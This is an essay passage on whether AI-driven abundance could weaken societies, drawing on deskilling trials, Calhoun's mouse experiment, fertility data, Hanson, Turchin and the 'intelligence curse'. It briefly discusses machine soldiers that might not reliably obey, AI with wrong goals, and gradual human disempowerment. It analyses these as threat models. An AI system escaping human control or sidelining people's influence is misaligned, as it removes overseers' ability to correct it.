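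Other university trials found gains. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam, which raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first, which is evidence against simply restricting access. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in science, engineering and mathematics, and found that AI tools built by instructors for their own classes improved learning.

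| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 in Sierra Leone | In class, led by teachers | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Low performers in 18 Tennessee schools | Optional help during practice, seldom used | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 at a US university | Added to existing courses | −0.37 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students | While studying for an exam | +0.23 |

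The tests differed, so the sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable, but results tended to be better where a teacher had planned how AI would fit into the lesson or students had a strong reason to learn. If that pattern holds, AI doesn't have to make people less capable. To prevent that, a society would need schools that made students do the thinking and students who saw some point in it, though people who never expect to need a job may have less reason to learn.

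### When does a lost skill matter?

Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone suffers for it. Giving up a skill can even help. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that students who used them generally did no worse at mathematics, and often did better if teachers built calculators into their lessons. But a chatbot can do the whole problem, while a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate.

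A lost skill matters most obviously when the machine fails. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, never understood what was happening, and crashed into the sea. All 228 people on board died. A crew that recognised the stall in time could have saved the plane. Recognising a stall is the kind of mental skill that Casner and colleagues found to be most fragile. But automation has also helped make flying far safer, so the skills pilots lose have to be weighed against the accidents it prevents.

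People also need skills to check a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were weaker at reading code and finding bugs, the skills they would need to notice an AI's mistakes. Losing trained people is dangerous if the machine makes errors they would catch. But if it is so much better than people that they can't find its errors, preserving their skills would add little protection, and the society would need some other way to check its work.

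People would still have to decide what a machine is for, even if it were perfectly reliable. A town could let AI plan its bus routes without anyone knowing how to draw up a timetable, but residents would still have to choose between frequent buses on a few roads and infrequent buses on many. They would choose badly if nobody realised there was a trade-off. Most of the research measures test scores or errors, so it provides almost no evidence on whether people who use AI get worse at this kind of judgement.

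### Do lost skills come back?

Most of these studies are short. The Turkish students had four sessions with the chatbot, the programmers had one, and the Polish doctors had used AI for three months at most. Even the two-year trial in Tennessee covered a small part of a childhood. Short studies could exaggerate the harm if people gradually learn to use AI well, or miss it if skills take years to fade.

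Budzyń and colleagues didn't test whether the doctors' detection rates recovered after a period without AI. But relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and found that relearning a list he seemed to have forgotten took less time than learning it had. A rusty pilot can probably recover her skills with some hours in a simulator, though this will only help in an emergency if she has practised beforehand.

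Organisations can also maintain a skill that nobody needs day to day. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Armies therefore drill, even in long periods of peace.

A skill that a whole generation never learned is harder to restore, because somebody has to teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. This was fairly easy because other people still knew how, including at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If everyone had stopped for sixty years, the Navy would have had to work from books. A rich society could avoid that by paying some people to keep practising important skills. Henrich's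 model implies a minimum number of people for each skill, but nobody can calculate it without knowing α and β, which he hoped experiments would measure.

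## Do birth rates and mouse experiments show that plenty defeats itself?

Three popular arguments that abundance itself destroys societies are based on a mouse colony that died out in the 1970s, falling birth rates, and the economist Robin Hanson's theory that rich and peaceful societies let harmful customs spread. The mouse colony is poor evidence because the mice were overcrowded and couldn't leave. The fall in birth rates is a real problem, but it is also happening fast in countries that aren't rich. Hanson's theory is harder to dismiss, mainly because nobody has properly tested it.

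### The mice of Universe 25

In July 1968 John Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a square metal pen, 2.57 metres on each side. He called it Universe 25. The mice had no predators and as much food, water and nesting paper as they wanted. The 256 nest boxes had room for 3,840 mice, and the food hoppers could have fed 9,500. The tops of the walls were too smooth to climb.

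As Calhoun reports in *Death Squared*, the first litters arrived after 104 days. The population then doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620 on day 315. After that it doubled only every 145 days, and it peaked at 2,200 on day 560. No mouse born after day 600 survived past weaning. By June 1972 only 122 mice were left, nearly all too old to breed, and Calhoun projected that the last male would die in May 1973. According to the magazine Distillations, the colony was extinct by spring 1973.

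Calhoun blamed crowding and confinement. In the wild, young mice that can't find a place in a group move away, and many die, but in the pen they had to stay. Defeated males gathered in heaps on the floor and attacked one another. The dominant males wore out and stopped defending their territories, so nursing mothers had to fight off intruders and began to attack their own young too. Mice that grew up in these conditions never learned to court or to raise a litter. Calhoun called the males among them "beautiful ones" because they never fought and had no scars.

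His colleague Halsey Marsden moved some of the mice to roomy new pens, but they still hardly bred. Of all the experiment's results, this one looks most like a loss of adaptive capacity.

The experiment can't show that plenty caused any of this, because Calhoun didn't vary food and space separately. At the peak, each mouse had about 30 square centimetres of floor, roughly half the area of a playing card, plus room in the nest boxes and wire tunnels. To isolate the effect of plenty, he would have needed a similar pen with scarce food, and another with plentiful food and a way out. The government breeding colony that supplied his mice resembled the second pen. Those mice also had ample food and no predators, but staff kept taking young ones away, and the colony went on breeding.

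Even Calhoun's animals didn't always overrun their space. In 1947 he put five pregnant rats in a quarter-acre outdoor pen that he thought could hold 5,000. *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008) reports that the population levelled off at about 150 and never passed 200 in the two years he watched it.

Other researchers who crowded mice got different results. In a 1966 thesis, Alexander Kessler described two colonies he had started with mice of four strains. They became even more crowded than Universe 25, and many infants died, but the populations stayed stable and the adults were generally healthy. Mice he moved to roomier pens bred normally again. In 1971, Hammock used a different strain and found that the colony stopped growing at a low density and recovered whenever some mice were removed.

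Calhoun's eight founding mice all came from one inbred strain, so the sterility could have been partly inherited. An infection could also have caused it. Calhoun tested for bacteria when the pen was fullest and found nothing to explain the decline, but that test wouldn't detect a virus. Either cause would also explain why Marsden's mice failed to breed in their new pens.

Gwizdałła and Duś (2026), in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, tried to simulate Calhoun's mouse colony. They point out that he ran this experiment only once and left out many key numbers. Simulations with identical settings ended with very different populations, and some colonies died out early. Of thousands of runs, only a few dozen came close to Calhoun's figures for day 315. Gwizdałła and Duś had to guess many of the settings, so real colonies may vary less than the simulated ones. Still,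 one colony is clearly too few to establish a general law.

### What crowding does to people

Calhoun thought the same thing could happen to humans, and in the 1960s and 1970s researchers looked for signs of it in cities, prisons and student dormitories. Ramsden and Adams describe the results as inconsistent. Some studies linked density to social problems, some found no link, and a few found the opposite.

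De Waal, Aureli and Judge (2000), in *Coping with Crowding*, compared countries and found no meaningful link between population density and murder. The Netherlands was 13 times as densely populated as the United States, but its murder rate was about an eighth as high. National density is a crude measure of how crowded people's lives are, but the researchers still found no link after adjusting for the share of people living in large cities.

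Researchers also studied 122 rhesus monkeys at three sites, the roomiest of which gave each monkey about 2,000 times as much space as the most crowded. Crowded males were no more aggressive, and they groomed other monkeys more, which calms them. Crowded females fought more but also groomed unrelated females more. These monkeys had adapted to crowding, unlike the mice in Universe 25.

Population density may affect how many children people have. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reviews many studies in which people in denser places had fewer children, though a comparison of 122 countries found no link between density and teenage births. One explanation is that people in crowded places face more competition for good jobs, so they study longer, marry later and spend more on each child. Couples who do this are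 adjusting to their circumstances, unlike Calhoun's mice, which had litters and then abandoned them.

### Is wealth lowering birth rates?

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The European Union's rate fell to 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its records began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). The American birth rate is also at a record low, although births are rising among women over 30, as Mann reports in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). If women are having children later, current rates understate how many they will eventually have.

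For most of the past century, richer countries had fewer children, which is why people blame wealth for low birth rates. That pattern has weakened, and countries can now have few children without being rich. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that the world's fertility rate has probably fallen below replacement. They studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that the recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. In an interview titled *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde says that Thailand now has a lower rate than Europe, and Mexico City a lower one than Tokyo. Israel is rich and still has a rate of nearly 3 children per woman. Very religious families account for part of this, but secular Israelis also have more children than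 most Europeans.

Windfalls are a better test, because they change people's wealth and little else. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish men who won large lottery prizes later had more children, but prizes had no clear effect on the number women had. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson (2018) found that births rose in parts of the United States where fracking for oil and gas had raised local incomes. Winners of Georgia's 1832 land lottery also had slightly more children than losers. So money by itself seems to raise births a little, if it has any effect.

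Other changes that tend to come with economic growth, such as higher pay for women, could explain why births fall. A woman who leaves work for two years to raise a child gives up $40,000 if she earns $20,000 a year, and $120,000 if she earns $60,000. A lottery prize makes a child easier to afford without raising this cost. If lost pay is the main reason births have fallen, people who were rich but had no jobs to give up might have more children.

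The cost of schooling may also help explain falling birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde has modelled how parents choose between having more children and paying for more education for each, and The Penn Gazette's *demographic winter is coming* reports that the model strongly links falling fertility to rising education. Contraception makes small families easier, but it can't fully explain the decline, since French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, when most of the country was poor and nobody had modern contraceptives.

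Ideas about how large a family should be also affect birth rates. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread across Brazil of a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Women had fewer children in areas that could receive the network.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that none of the usual explanations fits the worldwide pattern. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have no children. They call this a conjecture, and it would be hard to disprove because "modern life" covers so much.

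*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) claims that once prosperity has lowered a society's birth rate, no economic incentive can raise it again. The American baby boom is a counterexample. The US fertility rate rose from a little over 2 children per woman in the 1930s to more than 3.5 in the late 1950s, while Americans were getting much richer. The boom shows that wealth doesn't rule out a recovery from today's low rates, but it doesn't show that they will recover, since the US rate later fell again.

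A low birth rate doesn't show that a society has lost adaptive capacity, because people may want fewer children. Failed attempts to raise it are more relevant. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion on the problem since 2006, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and has recovered only slightly since. This shows that a rich and capable state can recognise a problem and still not know how to solve it. But the case is hard to count as support for Tainter, Turchin or Ibn Khaldun, because it doesn't involve the costly administration, surplus elites or lost courage that they blame for decline.

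### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population could end economic growth even if nobody became less capable. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the idea that living standards rise because people discover things that everyone can use. Knowledge grows at the rate

g = α × N^λ / A^β

where *N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of ideas, and α sets how productive people are at finding new ones. λ measures how much extra people add when many are already looking, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. If *N* keeps shrinking, *g* falls towards zero.

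The table applies Jones's equations to a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year and whose income per person initially grows by 1 per cent a year. λ is 1 in both cases. The second value of β comes from work by Bloom and colleagues on the falling productivity of research.

| | Ideas stay as easy to find (β = 0) | Ideas get harder to find (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after 100 years | 0.37% a year | 0.13% a year |
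| Income per person after 100 years | 88% higher | 43% higher |
| Income per person in the long run | 172% higher | 59% higher |

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". It is stagnation rather than collapse, because income per person never falls. In slides discussing *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Sam Kortum wrote that he wasn't sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times as rich as we are.

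The model could also be wrong about the population. Jones acknowledges that groups with many children may become a larger share of it, and mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. The world also has a great deal of unused talent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes another paper, in which Jones asks how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors.

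AI that can do research would change the result more than any of this, because growth would then depend on the total research effort of people and machines, which can rise while the population falls. With the second set of values in the table, research effort that grew by 4 per cent a year would eventually raise income by about 1.3 per cent a year, however few people were left. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation and estimates that, once AI contributes as much research as people do, a decade could bring as much technological progress as more than 300 years at the usual pace.

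That estimate assumes AI can do nearly every part of research. If each discovery still needed some step that only people could do, such as running a long clinical trial, a shortage of people could slow progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a model in which automating research speeds up discovery at first, but beyond a certain point researchers combine ideas that are too similar, and knowledge grows more slowly. Nobody knows whether real research has such a point. Either way, Jones's argument gives little reason to expect stagnation in a society where AI does most of the research.

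### Does peace let bad customs spread?

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks falling birth rates are a symptom of something broader, which he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises the theory, which has four main premises:

1. Competition between cultures does more to weed out harmful customs than changes within a culture do.
2. There are far fewer separate cultures than there used to be. Countless peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and educated people everywhere now share many of the same values.
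3. Because of wealth, health and peace, a culture with harmful customs rarely dies out.
4. Technology keeps changing the conditions people live in, while activists change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival.

If all four are true, customs will tend to drift, and more of them will become harmful with nothing to correct them. Wealth is only part of the cause. A poor world could drift in the same way if it were peaceful and closely connected, and a rich world might avoid this if it were divided into many rival cultures.

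The first premise is doubtful for changes as fast as those of the past two centuries. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out or broke up to estimate that competition between groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single useful custom. Most useful modern customs must therefore have spread in other ways, such as by people copying what worked elsewhere. People can also give up harmful practices without their culture dying. After researchers showed that lead in petrol was poisoning children, one country after another banned it, and in 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling it for cars.

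Hanson's main evidence is the falling birth rate, which he calls the clearest case of a harmful cultural trend in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, because healthy species don't normally shrink in times of plenty. He also considers a rival explanation, that old habits have stopped working in new conditions. For example, contraception lets people follow traditional norms about love and marriage without having children. This explanation doesn't require competition between cultures to have weakened.

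The direction of the trend is also hard to explain by drift. If hundreds of separate cultures were changing at random, birth rates should have risen in some and fallen in others, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found downward trends in 219 of 236 countries. Hanson could reply that these countries now share one culture, which happened to drift in a bad direction. But that would leave only one case, which isn't enough to tell whether the change was random.

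Competition between cultures hasn't stopped completely. The Amish, a Christian farming community in North America, now number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries, though more of them might leave as the community grew. Hanson accepts that differences in birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but thinks they take centuries to have much effect.

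Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, objects that Hanson treats people as merely physical and that his theory resembles Theodore Roosevelt's praise of strife. The resemblance may be a good reason to reject war as a remedy, but it doesn't show the theory is false.

A fair test would have to distinguish drift from ordinary cultural change, in which people give up a custom when it stops being worth the trouble. Researchers could list customs that measurably damage a society, such as by spreading disease or leaving it unable to pay its debts. They would need to choose the list in advance and leave out low birth rates, which inspired the theory. They could then compare societies with similar incomes but different amounts of competition from their neighbours. If Hanson is right, harmful customs should spread more often and last longer in the sheltered societies, even after people there know about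 the harm. If people in both kinds of society drop harmful customs equally quickly, ordinary cultural change is the better explanation. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

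## What follows for societies made rich by AI?

The old theories' ideas about who gets the income and whether rulers still need their people apply best to a society made rich by AI. The fear that wealth makes people soft applies worst, because it depends on people doing the fighting. None of the four theories covers the newer worry that institutions might keep running smoothly while most people lose any influence over them.

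### What the forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he discussed economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would double an economy every four to seven years. He also warned that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and leave a few people with enormous fortunes.

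In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that intelligence and energy will become extremely plentiful in the 2030s. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will get rich fast enough to afford policies that nobody could seriously consider before. In 2021 he had suggested one such policy, a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land, with the proceeds shared among all adults. He estimated that within a decade it could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year.

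Elon Musk goes further and promises a "universal high income". In November 2025 he said that work would become optional within ten to twenty years, and compared it to growing vegetables for pleasure instead of buying them.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do with abundance, without predicting that it will come. He thinks losing jobs is the easier problem, since people could still raise children, keep fit and learn things. It would be harder to find a purpose if machines did all of that better too. Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that this society is well governed, which theories of decline give reason to doubt.

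### Professionals without positions

Turchin's essay on generative AI, *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, begins with the horses that engines replaced. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. Horses have no social power, so they did not rebel. American men without degrees have some, but not much. Their wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and without leaders from the elite they have mostly been limited to voting for populists.

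AI threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates start on around $190,000 a year and about half on around $60,000, and many of them owe $160,000 or more. If AI takes over much of lawyers' work, he expects a destabilising shock lasting perhaps a decade, although he thinks people will eventually learn to work with the machines.

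He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. That estimate is of tasks rather than jobs, and a firm whose lawyers spend less time on each contract might cut its fees and attract more clients. Small Wars Journal (2025) uses Turchin's theory to argue that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the country. It also treats an estimate of work that could be automated as an estimate of job losses, citing Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million jobs as the number AI could wipe out.

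AI would create surplus elites by eliminating positions that people already held or had trained for. In Turchin's English and American cases, by contrast, the number of people seeking positions usually grew faster than the number of positions. The nearest case in his work is England before the Wars of the Roses, when nobles lost income and positions after the Black Death.

White-collar work in the United States shows some signs of a squeeze. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if the growth of 2005–19 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers are cutting back on hiring more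 than they are laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole.

A shortage of first jobs is closer to what Turchin fears than layoffs would be, because it blocks people who are still trying to get in. But the researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The 1.5 million figure also depends on assuming that the earlier growth would have continued. Openings have since risen in two of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October 2026 they rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, though the rate of hiring across the economy didn't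 change. According to the subtitle of the study, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research*), AI is also opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them.

Even a large surplus of frustrated graduates might not cause the unrest Turchin expects. Studies of Chile and the United States found little sign that surplus elites added to unrest after accounting for hardship and weak state finances. Turchin also told a reader of his essay that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages had peaked in the late 2010s and was falling, though he considers this a minor factor.

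If Turchin is right, the remedy is to create more elite positions or make it matter less who gets them. Asked what to do with surplus elites, he suggested jobs created by the state, stopping the flow of wealth from workers to the rich, and encouraging people to leave the rat race. According to his website, he argued against restricting access to universities in an October 2026 article in Le Monde, which also reported sociologists' objections to his thesis. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, also wants governments to create jobs, in caregiving, education and public services, and to put full employment ahead of cash payments. Such jobs would help people who need pay and a place in society, but would do less for those who want elite positions, such as a seat in the Senate.

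### Cheaper solutions, or one more layer?

Societies made rich by AI would still have to keep solving new problems, as Tainter assumes, but his premise that each solution tends to take more resources than the last might no longer hold. The clearest evidence against that premise comes from mathematics.

The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of these problems within a few months. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

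These solutions were also cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was between about $1,000 and $11,000. The top of that range is about what an American professor earns in a month. About 63 per cent of the results were full solutions, and another 27 per cent settled special cases.

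This shows that returns to research can rise sharply in an old field where people had already solved the easier problems. But the mathematician Tao (2026) warns that researchers are now using up the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but we would learn nothing from solving most of them. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. AI could therefore make each problem easier to solve and still leave mathematicians with fewer problems worth solving.

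Mathematics is also an unusually easy case. Software can check a proof written in a suitable form, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof of this kind. Proving a theorem requires no clinical trial, planning permission or agreement from neighbours. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

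More importantly, a theorem needs no upkeep, while Tainter's theory is about things a society has to pay for every year, such as granaries, garrisons and tax offices. Many of the problems these solve also come from rivals, who can improve as well. If two hostile states both use AI to find flaws in each other's computer systems, each may spend more and be no safer than before.

AI could reduce the burden of administration but also add to it, as the invented kingdom from the discussion of Tainter shows. Each layer of administration there used 10 units of grain. Suppose AI cuts this to 4 units. With three layers, the surplus rises from 47 to 65. The king now has a reason to add a fourth layer, because its benefit of 5 exceeds the grain it uses, and the surplus rises to 66. If the AI later fails and each layer uses 10 units again, he has a surplus of 42, where three layers would have left him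 47. The loss would be greater if the clerks who knew how to do the work by hand had all gone.

AI also needs power stations, data centres and people or other systems to check what it does. Whether this is a burden in Tainter's sense depends on how the resources needed to maintain AI compare with those it saves, and nobody has measured that for a whole society. On his theory, a large gain in productivity should delay decline, as coal and oil did. The danger would be commitments that a society couldn't keep up without AI.

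### Is AI income like oil income?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "the intelligence curse" for the fear that AI will make governments and companies neglect their people. Governments educate people and keep them healthy partly because workers produce goods and pay taxes. If AI does the work, those who own or tax it can get rich without other people's labor. They then have less reason to pay for schools, wages, or support for people without jobs. The governments of oil states face a similar temptation.

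Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago thinks it resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. But coal and oil had different political effects. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal helped workers win political rights because moving it took many miners and railwaymen, who could bring a country to a halt by striking. Oil flowed through wells and pipelines that needed few workers. The number of workers mattered more than who owned the fuel, so if AI replaces most labour, oil is the better comparison.

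The findings on oil support the political half of the argument better than the economic half. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is only weak evidence that it slows growth. Most of the political evidence also comes from countries that weren't democracies when the oil money arrived. It therefore gives more reason to worry that AI revenue would entrench an existing autocracy than that it would turn a democracy like Denmark into one. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay series Drago later wrote with Laine, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions overcome the curse. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to using Norway as reassurance.

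The resource curse could be milder with AI than with oil. An oilfield brings in large profits because few places have one. If several companies sell AI of similar quality, or give it away, competition will push its price towards the cost of running it, and most of the gain will go to users. People who can use powerful AI cheaply might also start businesses with it, as long as customers still have money to spend.

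Other differences between AI wealth and oil wealth could make things worse. Norway can tax oil profits heavily because the oil can't move, but a company may be able to run its data centres in another country. Kuwait's rulers still need foreign workers, and they need citizens to staff their ministries and police, but a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could do without both.

The same reader doubted that the scenario would last long enough to matter. It seems to require AI that can do every job but isn't dangerous in itself, owned by a few parties who stay roughly equal. AI may well keep improving past that point. But a curse that lasted only twenty years could still do great harm, since governments could cut schools and pensions quickly.

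### Who commands the machines?

Ibn Khaldun thought comfort ruined dynasties because people who had grown up behind walls couldn't defend the dynasty. If machines defend a country, the courage of its citizens matters much less. Glubb feared that the ablest young people would choose money over service, but this is also less of a danger if AI earns most of the money, because fewer of them will be able to make that choice. Some might go into public life instead, and others might do very little.

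Ibn Khaldun's account of how rulers treat their allies holds up better. In it, rulers push out their relatives once they no longer need them, even if nobody has become soft. AI could make allies unnecessary much sooner. A president with obedient machines wouldn't need to keep generals, police chiefs or party members happy.

Rulers have often depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. In Petrograd in 1917, regiments sent to put down protests joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Machines that replaced soldiers wouldn't refuse unless designed to, so control over them could decide who rules.

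The Abbasid caliphs tried to solve the same problem with Turkish slave soldiers, who had no local ties and were supposed to be loyal only to them. In 861 some of these soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and three more caliphs died in the next nine years as their commanders fought over the throne. The guards were excellent fighters, but the dynasty no longer controlled them. Machine soldiers would be safer only if they reliably obeyed orders, and engineers can't yet guarantee that.

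Solidarity would also still matter among the people in charge. Turchin wrote in 2026 that polities last only while they stay cohesive, particularly among elites. A few hundred owners and officials who distrusted one another could wreck a country even if its citizens were comfortable and peaceful. Ibn Khaldun would have recognised that danger, though he would have expected a tougher tribe to defeat the survivors, and such a tribe may not exist.

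Comfort could also weaken people's judgment. Even if machines handle floods and epidemics, people still have to decide what the machines should protect first and notice when they are doing it badly. Pilots and students who rely on machines often get worse at tasks like these. This loss of skill is a better reason to worry about comfort than lost courage, and training could reduce it.

### Losing influence without a revolt

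Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how people could lose control of their societies even if AI never rebels and its abilities improve only gradually. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well.
2. This is partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, officials and soldiers.
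3. As AI replaces those people, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves nothing.
4. Competition rewards whoever hands over more to AI, even when the result is bad for people. A company that keeps human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that don't need workers can use their wealth to change the law, and a government that doesn't need taxpayers can ignore their objections.
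6. Eventually people can't take back their influence. Since human beings need food, land and energy that these systems could use for other purposes, people might not even survive.

The argument depends heavily on the second step, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. New Zealand, however, gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Pensioners are another counterexample, because most produce little for the market and democracies spend a great deal on them. But they have votes and working relatives, and they live in countries that still depend on most of the population. Nobody has seen what happens to people's rights in a country that depends on almost none of its population.

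*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this kind of catastrophe is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent, if the AI shared their aims. It asks why society couldn't deal with each problem as it appeared. The answer depends on speed. People can respond while officials still need their cooperation, but by the fifth step the public may see the problem clearly and have nothing to bargain with.

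Some critics add that if everyone had an AI that did what they wanted, it would warn them before they gave up too much. Defenders of the argument reply that companies and states, rather than individuals, build and use most AI, so it will mostly serve their aims. A warning would also be of little use to someone who couldn't act on it. For example, a clerk may know that she will lose her job to automation, and her employer may know that his rivals will automate if he doesn't.

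Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on more sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. New technologies have usually provoked arguments, political campaigns and organised resistance, any of which could slow AI down or redirect it. People also act on what they expect. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI has changed very much.

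He is probably right that people would resist, but they might fail. In that case, Turchin and Kulveit could both be right about different stages of the same process. Turchin predicts revolt because displaced professionals can still organise and their country still needs some of them. Kulveit's later steps describe a time when it needs none of them and people have about as much power as Turchin's horses. If the unrest led to laws that gave people a secure share of AI's income and a say in its use, the second stage might never arrive.

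Gradual disempowerment isn't a collapse as Tainter defines it, because the society could keep all its institutions and add more. Records of when empires ended are therefore very weak evidence of how likely gradual disempowerment is.

### Where history stops helping

Past abundance was local. Nauru could turn to Australia when its phosphate ran out, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire carried on when the western half collapsed. Abundance from AI could reach most of the world at about the same time and depend on a few systems. A fault in one of them could affect many countries, with no unaffected neighbour to help them or show them another way of living. On the other hand, there might be no poorer rival to conquer them.

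Most people under the Romans and the Abbasids were farmers who saw little of the luxury that moralists complained about, so we can't learn from those empires what happens when nearly everyone is comfortable. The best evidence on that comes from today's rich countries, and it covers less than a century. These countries generally lose fewer people to storms and floods than poor countries do.

Finally, rich societies have always needed human labour. Even the most extravagant court depended on peasants to feed it and soldiers to guard it, and they could withhold their work. Tainter's taxpayers could abandon their farms, Ibn Khaldun's merchants could stop investing, and Turchin's unpaid workers could riot in cities that needed them. If AI removes that dependence, it also removes the main way that trouble has forced rulers to change.

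History is therefore a better guide to the next few decades, while people still do much of the work, than to a world in which they do almost none.

### One country, two ways of sharing

A hypothetical country of 10 million people produces $500 billion a year, or $50,000 per person. Pay makes up $300 billion of this, an average of $30,000 per person. Over twenty years, AI triples output to $1,500 billion, but total pay falls by half to $150 billion. The other $1,350 billion goes to the owners of the machines.

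If a public fund owned them, it could pay everyone $90,000 a year and still have $450 billion for investment and public services. The average person would also earn $15,000 from work, for a total of $105,000. If 100,000 people owned them instead, each would receive $13.5 million a year before tax and investment, and everyone else would live on about $15,000.

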